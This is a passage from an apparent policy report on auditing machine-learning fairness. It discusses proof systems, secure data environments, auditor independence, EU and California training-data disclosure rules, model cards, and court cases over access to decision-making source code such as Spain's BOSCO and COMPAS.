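A valid proof can still mislead if the test data do not resemble the people the model will be used on. A bank might choose test applications on which its model happens to do well. *ZK-SR117* proposes using a random number to select the rows, and OATH avoids the problem by sampling real customers. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that six of nine published proof systems at least partly fail to ensure that a result holds on fresh data, though FairProof and OATH were not among the six. Comparing groups also requires correct group labels, and labels guessed from customers' surnames may be wrong.

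Cryptography also cannot settle which fairness measure is right. DWP could have proved how much more often its model flagged foreign claimants than British ones without revealing anything else about the model, but people would still have disagreed about whether the gap was acceptable. Equal approval rates are the easiest measure to prove because the proof needs no data on outcomes, but a model with equal approval rates can still wrongly reject one group more often than another.

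A commitment also does not guarantee that the bank uses the committed model. The bank could pass the audit with one model and run another unless it proves that individual decisions came from the committed model, as in FairProof, or lets an auditor check a sample of them, as in OATH. Even then, a manager can overrule the model, or the bank can send some applicants through a process that no proof covers.

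### A hospital triage model

Suppose an English hospital uses a supplier's model to rank emergency patients by urgency, and that the supplier trained it on the hospital's records. A patients' group suspects that it underrates people from some ethnic minorities. The most dangerous error is to rate an urgent case as non-urgent, so an auditor needs each patient's score, ethnicity and later outcome. The hospital counts a case as urgent if the patient went to intensive care within a day. These are invented figures for one year:

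| | White patients | South Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases | 1,600 | 200 |
| Rated non-urgent by the model | 160, or 10% | 34, or 17% |

The 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is probably not due to chance. But the definition of urgency may hide part of the problem. If doctors were slower to send South Asian patients to intensive care, some of those patients' urgent cases are missing from the table, and the model may have learned the same pattern from the records. The auditor has to go back to the records and try another definition, such as death within a week.

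A secure research environment is the best choice here because it allows that second look without giving anyone a copy of the data. A gated download would give every approved user detailed records of patients who might be identifiable and never agreed to this. An interface to the model would not provide outcomes. A cryptographic proof could confirm the 10% and 17% figures, but only for the hospital's own definition of urgency. An appointed auditor could do all the work, but nobody else could repeat it. In the secure environment, a second team can rerun the first team's code.

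The hospital should put the records, the weights and the supplier's code into the environment, and researchers should sign confidentiality agreements to protect the supplier's secrets. A committee that includes patients and is controlled by neither the hospital nor the supplier should approve the researchers. The hospital can publish the table of counts and the auditors' code. The supplier should also publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights, so that auditors can check that they are testing the model used in the emergency department.

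Under this arrangement, the hospital has to pay staff to vet applications and check results, and a journalist would probably not qualify for access. But it fits existing policy, since the NHS already treats secure environments as the default for research on its data. From March 2029, the European Health Data Space rules will require EU hospitals to make many records available in a similar way.

### Friendly auditors

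Critics of controlled access say that owners will give access to people who are unlikely to cause trouble. An auditor who hopes the company will hire them again has a reason to be lenient. In 2021 the recruitment company HireVue announced that an outside audit had found its assessments fair. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and objected that the audit covered one narrow use and left out the most criticized features, such as the analysis of applicants' faces.

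The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly selected half of the factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then cut their emissions. Fairness is harder to recheck than emissions because auditors can honestly choose different measures, so it is more important that the owner does not choose the auditor.

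The DSA's rules on yearly audits partly protect auditors' independence. An auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, the same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, and it cannot have sold the platform related services in the previous year. But the platform still picks the firm. Article 40 gives the choice to a regulator, which prevents friendly selection but causes the delays described above. Where no law applies, the contract should let auditors publish without the owner's approval and give the owner only a short, fixed period to point out personal data or trade secrets. Owners can also publish how many applications they refused and why.

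Owners have a legitimate reason to vet applicants. In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Checking how applicants will store and use the data could have addressed that risk, though checking whether they have criticised the company would not. Someone other than the owner can carry out the check on storage and use.

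## Rules and guidelines on what to publish and document

Most of the releases described so far were voluntary. The EU and California now require many developers to publish something about their training data, and conferences, journals and hosting sites also have rules. Hardly any of these rules require error rates by group, which auditors usually need most. Two proposals go further. *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* (Yap and Lim, 2022) sets out a fairness report for companies in general, and Partnership on AI wants tools that score criminal defendants to be open to researchers.

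| Rule | What the developer discloses | To whom | Protection for secrets | Would it reveal a gap between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary (law) | Main sources of training data | Everyone | Less detail for licensed and private data | No |
| EU technical documentation (law) | How it built and tested the model | Regulators on request, and in part firms that build on the model | Regulators must keep it confidential | Perhaps, but not to the public |
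| California's AB 2013 (law) | Twelve points about training data | Everyone | The summary need only be "high-level" | No |
| Datasheet (professional practice) | Who and what a dataset contains | Users of the dataset | The author decides | Only gaps in the data |
| Model card (professional practice) | A model's purpose, limits and test results | Users of the model | The author decides | If it includes the right measure |
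| NeurIPS checklist (conference rule) | Licences, safeguards, access to code | Reviewers and readers | Authors may decline with a reason | Seldom |
| Yap and Lim (proposal) | Fairness measures and corrections, plus the data or an audit of them | Everyone | An audit can replace the data | Often |
| Partnership on AI (proposal) | Training data, design and model | Researchers | None for trade secrets | Yes, with records of outcomes |

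### The EU's summary of training data

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content using the Commission's template. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining, but the Act does not require them to publish that policy.

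According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers every stage of training, but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering. The level of detail depends on the source:

- **Public datasets:** the provider names the large ones.
- **Websites:** it names the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Smaller firms can name the top 5% or the top 1,000.
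- **Licensed data:** it discloses little, because the rights holders already know about the deal.
- **Other private datasets:** it names only those that are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.
- **Data from users:** it gives minimal information.
- **Synthetic data:** it names the general-purpose models that produced them, if those are on the market.

The provider reports the total amount of each type of data, such as text or images, only as one of three very broad ranges. It can keep the exact mix of sources secret.

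The Commission seems optimistic in hoping that firms building on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse its data are and correct for any gaps. Suppose an employer wants to know whether a model was trained on much English written by Nigerians. The summary may name large news sites and a public collection of web pages, but it need not state how much of the text comes from Nigeria. The provider can leave out most small community websites, and a start-up that scraped a million sites could name just 1,000 of them. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used an unlisted site.

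The summary is more useful for helping an auditor decide what to test for, for instance when it names a public dataset in which earlier audits found racist material. But a firm that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model only has to summarise the data it added, so the auditor may also need to trace the original model.

The AI Act addresses bias more directly in its rules on technical documentation, which must describe, where applicable, how the provider looked for identifiable biases in its data. The provider must give this documentation to regulators on request, and a shorter version to firms that build on the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", though they still have to publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture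 and information on use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The exemption is reasonable in that outsiders can test open weights, but they can't learn from the weights whether the developer looked for bias in the data.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order corrections and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission in charge, checks whether the provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether it used a particular work. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so auditors may find no summary for an older model.

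For systems that score job applicants or borrowers, the Act's high-risk rules will be more relevant than Article 53. Providers will have to tell the organisations that use such a system how well it performs for specific groups, where appropriate. The omnibus has postponed this duty for many systems, and the public will not automatically get the figures.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to screen applicants to commission a yearly independent audit and post selection rates by sex and ethnicity. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so outsiders could not tell which of the other employers were breaking it.

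### California's AB 2013 and the challenge by xAI

California's law covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text or images, so it does not apply to a model that only scores benefit claims or defendants. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of the training data for systems released since 2022 and offered to Californians, even free of charge. The current text, archived in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve points that the summary must cover:

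- the datasets' sources or owners, their purpose in the system, their approximate size, and the types of data or labels in them
- whether they include works protected by intellectual property rights, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- any cleaning, when the data were collected and first used, and whether the developer used synthetic data

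None of these points concerns how well the data represent different groups. A developer might have to disclose that it labelled faces by ethnicity, but not how many faces of each ethnicity the dataset contained.

The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for trade secrets, but it requires only a "high-level summary". The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that legislators replaced a stricter "description of each dataset" with this phrase, and that it is unclear whether one summary of all the datasets is enough. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), so nobody could use it to find an underrepresented group.

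xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025 and posted a brief disclosure the next day. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes how a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused in March to suspend the law while the case continues.

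Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had argued mostly in generalities. It had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data. On free speech, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. The state therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary, an easier test than the one xAI wanted. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but a court will suspend a law only if the challenger is likely to win.

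xAI also argued in the case that the law's real purpose was to expose datasets "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". The judge replied that the phrase came from a trade union federation that had lobbied for the law, and that nothing in the statute suggests an attempt to control what models produce. Yet on appeal, according to Popular AI, California has argued that the summaries help people trace the possible sources of a system's biases. If the state later amended the law to require figures on bias, developers could more plausibly argue that it was regulating their models' opinions, although error rates are facts.

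The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. Developers must comply with the law in the meantime. The Knight Institute, which litigates for free speech, has filed a brief supporting greater transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even if California wins, xAI could still present specific evidence about its secrets later.

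### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers had designed fuller forms of documentation years before these laws. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry. A datasheet explains why the dataset's creators built it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, what people should use it for, and who will maintain it. It also states whether the dataset identifies groups, such as by age or gender, and how many people are in each.

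Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* discusses the benefits and drawbacks of listing unsuitable uses. A warning can prevent a misuse that looks harmless. For example, photographs labelled by facial expression may not be suitable for judging people's moods. But a company's lawyers may worry that such a list creates liability.

Maintaining a dataset also creates problems for auditors. If people withdraw consent, or a court expunges a criminal record, the publisher should remove the data and might block downloads of earlier versions. Auditors then can't compare how different systems perform on the old and new data. The publisher can reduce this problem by keeping a dated log of how many records it removed from each group.

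A model card is a similar document for a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in a 2019 paper. It covers the model's intended use, training and test data, known limits, and test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. Their sample card was for a model that detects smiles, and it gave several error rates for older and younger men and women. When the model classified someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for the other groups, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

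Datasheets and model cards have no formal exemption for secrets, because an author can simply leave an answer out.

### How completely authors document their data

Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, checked how often authors record the information that datasheets are meant to contain. They examined 4,041 data papers (articles that describe a dataset) published in the journals *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief* between 2015 and June 2023. They compared these with 232 papers from the datasets track at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences.

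| The paper describes | Journals | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where the data apply | 8% | 65% |
| Bias, privacy or other social concerns (datasets about people) | 12% | 58% |
| Who the people in the data are (datasets about people) | 64% | 38% |
| Who labelled the data (labelled datasets) | 4% | 2% |
| How the authors will maintain the data | 0.4% | 54% |

About 670 of the journal papers concerned people, and only about 80 of those mentioned a social concern. The study counted any mention, however brief, so these figures are generous. They are also approximate, because a language model extracted the answers, and some of those about the team that collected the data actually described the people in the data.

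Journal authors mostly supplied the information requested in the submission guidelines. For instance, 97% of their papers gave recommended uses. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues conclude that journals can improve documentation by asking for more. The NeurIPS figures support this, since the track encourages authors to follow the datasheet questions and 91% of its papers had such documentation attached. But NeurIPS authors work in the field that invented datasheets, so they might have written more documentation anyway.

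Encouraging documentation also has limits. Authors at NeurIPS described the people in their data less often than journal authors did, perhaps because fewer of them work in medicine, where describing patients is routine. Almost nobody in either group described the people who labelled the data. An auditor checking whether a toxicity dataset reflects its labellers' prejudices would usually have to write to the authors.

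### Conference and repository rules

NeurIPS also makes authors answer a checklist, which appears with the published paper. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, reproduce a recent version in their paper on fair classification. Several of its sixteen items affect what authors publish:

- **Licences and credit:** authors should cite the creators of any data, code or model they use, and state the version and the licence. For scraped data they should give the website's terms, and for a repackaged dataset both the old and new licences.
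- **Safeguards:** if a model or dataset has a high risk of misuse, authors should release it with protection such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. The guidelines ask for a "best faith effort".
- **Code and data:** authors may answer "no" and give a reason, unless the release is central to the paper, as with a new benchmark. They should still offer some way to check the results, such as access to a hosted model.
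- **New datasets and models:** authors should document them with a structured template and discuss whether people consented to the use of their material.

The checklist's licensing question would prevent many of the wrong licence labels that the Data Provenance Initiative found, if reviewers checked the answers. Under the checklist, reviewers are also not supposed to penalise authors for being honest about limitations, which removes one reason to hide a bad result. But authors can answer every question without testing whether a model treats groups differently.

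The item on safeguards can conflict with openness even in fairness research. The method in *FAIRSPLIT* concentrates information about a sensitive attribute, such as sex, in one part of the model and predicts from the rest. Shkabrii and colleagues warn that the weights therefore need protection. They published their code but no trained models, so others can repeat the experiments only by training their own.

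Since 2025, the NeurIPS track for datasets has had stricter rules than the general checklist. Authors must give reviewers access to a new dataset and describe it in Croissant, a format that software can read. The organisers can reject a submission without review if either the access or the description is missing.

Hosting sites have fewer requirements. Hugging Face encourages people to add a model card and provides a template with a section on bias, but it accepts models without a card. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on the site and found that authors most often filled in the section on training, while those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among those least often filled in. GitHub does not require a licence. Without one, its terms let other users view a public project and copy it within the site, but an auditor needs the owner's permission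 to publish a modified version. Zenodo, a research archive, gives each version of a dataset a permanent identifier, so a later auditor can cite the exact files. None of these sites checks a model for unfairness before it goes online.

### A fairness report that companies follow or explain

Yap and Lim want companies to report on fairness much as they report on their environmental impact. Under their scheme, a company would either comply with each point or explain publicly why it had not. It would:

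1. Disclose all its uses of machine learning, with detailed reports on models that make predictions or decisions about individuals.
2. Name the fairness measures it chose, explain why it rejected others, and describe the trade-offs.
3. Describe anything it did to correct bias.
4. Release its training datasets, or publish an independent audit of them.

Under the second point, DWP would have had to explain why it left the false positive rate out of its report on the benefits model. On the third, Yap and Lim think trade secrets are no valid excuse, because a company can describe a correction while revealing little about the model. The description matters because some corrections improve the reported measure without removing the bias. For example, researchers could still recover gender stereotypes from word lists that others had supposedly de-biased.

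They are more flexible about datasets, which can contain trade secrets and personal data. They suggest a licence that lets outsiders inspect the data only for fairness, but admit that a rival could train on it with little risk of detection. They also want data protection authorities to shield companies that follow official anonymisation guidelines. A company would have to disclose how it altered the data, since the changes might create or hide a bias.

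Yap and Lim apply the scheme to the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator analysed nearly 400,000 applications and found no unlawful discrimination. It explained that spouses who share accounts can still have different credit profiles, for instance if only one of them is named on the mortgage. Yap and Lim argue that the bank could have reduced the confusion by listing the attributes in its model, even if it kept applicants' data private. The list would have helped applicants understand their limits, but it would not have shown whether women were worse off. The regulator could check this only because it had the applications, so the audit is the more valuable part of the proposal.

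In their second case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face recognition software from DataWorks Plus wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. If the company had published the software's accuracy for each ethnic group, the city's civilian oversight board would have had better evidence when it reviewed the system.

A company can always explain instead of complying, which weakens this approach. Yap and Lim propose rewarding whistleblowers and penalizing companies that conceal deliberate omissions. This might catch a company that measured a gap and hid it, but not one that avoided measuring it.

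### Opening criminal risk tools

Partnership on AI proposes a stricter rule, which would forbid governments to deploy any criminal risk tool whose maker uses trade secrets to prevent scrutiny. Researchers in fields such as statistics, law and criminology could examine the training data, design and model before and after deployment. Under this rule, a Florida county could not use COMPAS unless its maker, Northpointe, let these researchers examine its calculations.

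Governments can buy or build tools that outsiders can inspect. Partnership on AI points out that the Netherlands and the UK have published details of their risk models. In 2019 Idaho passed a law that opens the data and records used to build or validate a pretrial risk tool to public inspection. The law also prevents the builder from using trade secrecy to withhold them from a party in a criminal case.

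The requirement lists the training data and the model but omits the later scores and outcomes, which the COMPAS audit relied on. A government that adopts the requirement should add these records to the list, with the usual protection for personal data.

### A complete model card that hides a gap

Suppose a company sells landlords a model that flags applicants likely to miss rent payments. It publishes a complete model card, including the intended use, data sources, licence and limitations. It follows Yap and Lim's advice to report accuracy by group as well as overall. In the card, the company reports 90% accuracy for both ethnic groups in the test and explains that it chose equal accuracy as its fairness measure because landlords find it easy to understand. The table below shows invented results for 2,000 past tenants, but the card includes only the accuracy row.

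| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who paid on time | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Tenants who missed payments | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, not flagged | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2.5% |

The model makes 100 mistakes in each group, but most of those in group A are flags on people who paid their rent, while most in group B are failures to flag people who did not. A reliable tenant in group A is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, and may be refused a home as a result. The groups missed payments equally often, so a difference in behaviour cannot explain the gap.

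The card would satisfy the NeurIPS request for structured documentation. It could also satisfy the comply-or-explain rule, because the company named its measure and gave a reason for choosing it. If the company also published the first four rows, readers could calculate all the common error rates, and a rival would learn almost nothing about how the model works.

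## Obtaining code and models from an owner who refuses

A tenant who suspected the model in the last example could ask the company for the rows it left off its model card, but the company could refuse. Owners who refuse usually cite copyright or trade secrecy, because handing over source code involves copying it and may reveal the secret.

Neither right automatically overrides a law or court order that requires disclosure. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, for example, leaves in place rules that require firms to reveal information in the public interest. How much an outsider can obtain depends mostly on who holds the files.

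| Who holds the files | Main way to demand them | How strong the claim to secrecy is |
|---|---|---|
| A public body that wrote its own program | Freedom of information law | Weak, since the body has no sales to lose |
| A public body that uses a supplier's program | Freedom of information law, or a legal challenge to the decision | Stronger, since rivals could copy the supplier's product |
| A private firm | Data protection law, or a court order for evidence in a lawsuit | Strong against the public, weaker against a judge or regulator |

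An organization that uses a supplier's program may not have the source code. In the United States, federal agencies can also withhold a supplier's confidential commercial information from the public. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, they no longer have to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm.

### How Civio came to ask for BOSCO's code

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills (the *bono social*). The discount is 35% for vulnerable consumers and 50% for severely vulnerable ones, according to the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment in the case (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*, 2025). Electricity companies enter applicants' details into BOSCO, a government-owned computer program that shows whether they qualify. No official reviews the result, and BOSCO gives no reason when it finds that someone does not qualify.

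Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, had built its own eligibility checker with Spain's competition regulator. Some users reported that the checker had found them eligible but their electricity company had turned them down, according to Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions*. In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the technical specification, test results and current source code of BOSCO, and any other document that explained how BOSCO worked.

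The ministry did not answer, which Spanish law treats as a refusal. In February 2019 the Transparency Council, which hears complaints about such refusals, ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the source code, because the council said copyright protected it. Civio received a description of the program's functions and a list of test cases showing how BOSCO should respond to each type of applicant.

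These documents were enough to reveal two faults. Large families qualify whatever their income, but BOSCO tried to check their tax records anyway. If a family had not agreed to the check, BOSCO reported that it could not do the calculation, and the family did not get the discount. BOSCO also refused people on widow's or widower's pensions who applied as pensioners, even if their low income entitled them to the discount by another route. Most people who receive these pensions in Spain are women, so this fault can also amount to unequal treatment by sex.

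Nobody has published how many people BOSCO wrongly refused. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, but it also attributes the low number to a complicated procedure and poor information.

Civio still wanted the code, because a specification describes what a program is supposed to do and the programmers may have written something else.

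### Two defeats in court

A Madrid court rejected Civio's claim in December 2021. It reasoned that because the eligibility rules are public, anyone refused the discount can challenge the decision by proving they qualify. The argument has some merit, since Civio's checker was based on the same public rules. But the right to challenge a refusal only helps people who suspect a mistake and have the time to contest it.

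The court also accepted that releasing the code would endanger security. An official who oversaw the system had warned that attackers could find unknown weaknesses in the code and use them to reach data on applicants' income, disabilities or experience of domestic violence. The National Court upheld the decision in April 2024. In *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code*, Civio mocks the official's further warning that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Civio replied that a well-written program keeps its passwords in separate files, and that the ministry could leave out the code that connects to the databases.

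In its closing submissions to the first court, Civio offered to accept only the part of the code that decides who qualifies. The judge refused to consider this because Civio had not asked for it at the start. The two courts ordered Civio to pay a total of €3,500 in costs. By the second ruling, the Transparency Council no longer opposed release.

### The Supreme Court's answer on each ground

On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo overturned both rulings, including the costs, and ordered the government to give Civio the source code. Spain's transparency law lets the government withhold information that would harm interests such as public security or intellectual property, but only if the refusal is justified and proportionate in the particular case. The court found that the National Court had never weighed these interests against the public's interest in the code.

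Civio had argued that BOSCO was in effect a regulation, and that regulations have no copyright. The court disagreed, and Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright covered the program. But the judges held that a mere risk of unauthorised use did not justify secrecy. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and that purpose is much weaker when a public body has written a program to carry out a legal duty. The government could also protect itself by having Civio agree in writing to use the code only for a limited purpose, or by forbidding it to pass the code on.

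**Security.** The judges accepted the finding that access to source code makes a program's weaknesses more dangerous. But this is true of every program, so if it justified refusal, nobody could obtain any public body's code. They added that outside scrutiny can also expose weaknesses early enough to fix them, and that the government had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

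The code contains the rules for processing applications but no applicants' personal details. The court therefore considered the danger to personal data only as part of the security risk.

The National Court had also cited government inspections, economic policy and the confidentiality of decision-making as grounds for refusing access. The Supreme Court dismissed these because nobody had explained how they applied.

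In favor of disclosure, the judges gave weight to the fact that BOSCO automatically decides whether people in need get help, and that a single error can affect everyone in the same position. Spain had no independent authority to check such programs. The court concluded that a description of BOSCO's functions was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check in detail whether the program follows the law.

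### How far the ruling reaches

The judges held that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and that courts must weigh the interests in each case. Civio (2025) reads the ruling more broadly, saying that it now applies to any program used by public administrations that affects citizens. A supplier that sells its program to many governments could argue that disclosure would hurt its business, an argument the Spanish state could not plausibly make about BOSCO. The order gives Civio the code but does not require the government to publish it.

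BOSCO is also an easy case technically, because its programmers wrote the eligibility rules by hand. A requester who wanted a learned model would also need its weights, and the court's reasoning on personal data would not automatically apply to those. A requester in Spain could, however, cite a 2022 equality law that the judges mention. The law directs public bodies to promote ways of reducing bias in the algorithms they use for decisions, covering design and training data.

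Courts elsewhere in Europe can consider the ruling but don't have to follow it. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for software that anyone may study and change, compares other countries in *The social value of the freedom to study source code*. A 2016 French law requires public bodies to release source code in certain circumstances, though French courts have sometimes blocked access. In the Netherlands, a volunteer failed to get the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates.

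### Whether the code has arrived

Civio won the case but had still not received the code at the end of 2025, according to its annual report, which lists enforcing the ruling as a goal for 2026. Civio also reports 1,266 cases between 2015 and March 2025 in which Spanish public bodies failed to comply with transparency rulings.

*Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, August 2026) announced a €25,000 grant for Civio to map non-compliance with the BOSCO judgment and prepare further cases, but did not mention whether the ministry had delivered the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* publishes the documents from the lawsuit, but not the source code. All the faults Civio has publicly described come from users' complaints and the papers it obtained in 2019. It has not published any findings from the code.

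### When a supplier holds the secret

Several disputes in the United States have concerned software that public bodies bought. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and referred to his COMPAS scores, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, kept its method secret and he could not check whether the scores were accurate.

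In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records that went into his scores, and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges in later cases from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports that contain the scores to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

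Checking a program's inputs is of limited use without knowing how the program weighs them. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record who was denied parole after a poor COMPAS score. He found that an official had answered one question wrongly, but he could not show how much the mistake had changed his score because Northpointe would not reveal the weights.

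Teachers in Houston got a better result. Their school district rated them partly on how much their pupils' test scores improved compared with a prediction, and used the ratings to dismiss some teachers. The software company SAS calculated the ratings and treated its method as a trade secret. The district admitted that teachers could not replicate their own ratings.

In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, reasoning that they had no meaningful way to find mistakes that could cost them their jobs. He did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public body's secret method is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, and paid their union's legal fees.

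The cases differ partly because the Houston district could dismiss a teacher largely because of a score, whereas the Wisconsin courts treated COMPAS as one consideration among several. The Houston approach is practical because a public body can stop using a program even if it cannot make the supplier disclose it. But the settlement did not establish whether SAS's method favoured teachers in richer schools, and other districts could go on using it.

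### When a private firm holds the secret

Freedom of information laws seldom reach private companies, but European data protection law gives people a right to information about automated decisions that significantly affect them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit information firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. A court there held that Dun & Bradstreet had to give her meaningful information about how it reached this result. The firm gave her little further information, and the Vienna city authority declined to enforce the ruling.

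In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain to a person, in a form they can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). Sending a complex formula is not enough, because few people could follow it. The company might meet the duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, a refused customer might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for longer.

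A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that a national law cannot decide this in advance by generally ruling out access where a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did.

The judgment helps an individual more than an auditor. It entitles the person to an explanation of one decision, but not to the code, the weights or the error rates for other people. An honest explanation of why one woman failed a credit check may not reveal that women fail under the same rule twice as often as men.

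Under two European rulings on discrimination, an owner can keep its model secret but may lose a discrimination case by doing so. In 1989 the Court of Justice considered a Danish employer whose pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less. It held that if women show that their average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, such an employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In 2012 it held that a rejected job applicant has no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a court may consider an employer's refusal to give any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

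| Case | Who held the secret | What the claimant wanted | What the claimant received |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO, Spain | A ministry | Technical documents and source code | The documents in 2019 and an order for the code in 2025, but no code by the end of that year |
| Loomis, Wisconsin | Northpointe, a supplier | A new sentence, without the secret scores | Neither a new sentence nor the method. Later defendants got written warnings |
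| Houston teachers, Texas | SAS, a supplier | An end to ratings they could not check | A promise not to dismiss them over unverifiable scores, and legal fees, but no code |
| Dun & Bradstreet, Austria | A private firm | An explanation of a refused contract | A ruling that she was entitled to one she could understand, with the secrecy claim left for the Austrian court to weigh |

### Wexler's case against a privilege in criminal trials

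An evidentiary privilege lets someone withhold relevant evidence from a trial, such as what a client told a lawyer in confidence. Many American states have a privilege for trade secrets, usually with an exception where secrecy would cause injustice. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argues that the trade secret privilege should not exist in criminal cases.

Her main example is Martell Chubbs, whom California charged with a murder committed in 1977. The evidence included an analysis by TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely a mixed DNA sample is to contain a particular person's DNA. Chubbs asked for the source code and the developer refused. In 2015 an appeals court sided with the developer because Chubbs had not shown that he needed the code to test the evidence.

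Wexler objects that defendants in this position have to explain what is wrong with a program they have never seen. She also argues that the privilege is unnecessary, because trade secret law is mainly meant to stop competitors from taking a firm's work, and a defendant is not a competitor. A judge can issue a protective order that lets the defence's expert examine the code but penalises anyone who reveals it or uses it for another purpose. If firms can withhold evidence altogether, they will claim secrecy more often than they need to, and few defendants can afford to challenge them. The privilege also suggests that the state values a company's property above a defendant's liberty.

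In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a defendant's experts could examine TrueAllele's code under a protective order. The developer had offered access only if the experts took notes by hand and accepted a $1 million penalty for a leak.

One case also suggests that reading the code can matter. In 2016 a federal judge made New York City's medical examiner give a defence expert the code of a DNA program that the office had developed. The expert found that the program sometimes discarded data in a way that its users would not necessarily notice, an issue the defence could not have raised from the program's published description. The office said that this did not affect the reliability of its results.

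### The owners' replies

A protective order reduces but does not remove the risk that a rival will get the method for free. An expert who has read one firm's code may later work for another, and cannot easily forget what they learned. The risk is greatest for a simple scoring tool, whose whole commercial value may lie in a short list of weights. With a large program, the developer can show an auditor one part without giving away the rest.

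Vendors of forensic software also argue that testing a program on samples with known answers is a better check than reading millions of characters of code. Such tests are often the only way to measure an error rate, but they cannot cover every kind of case, and a defendant needs to know whether the program worked in his own.

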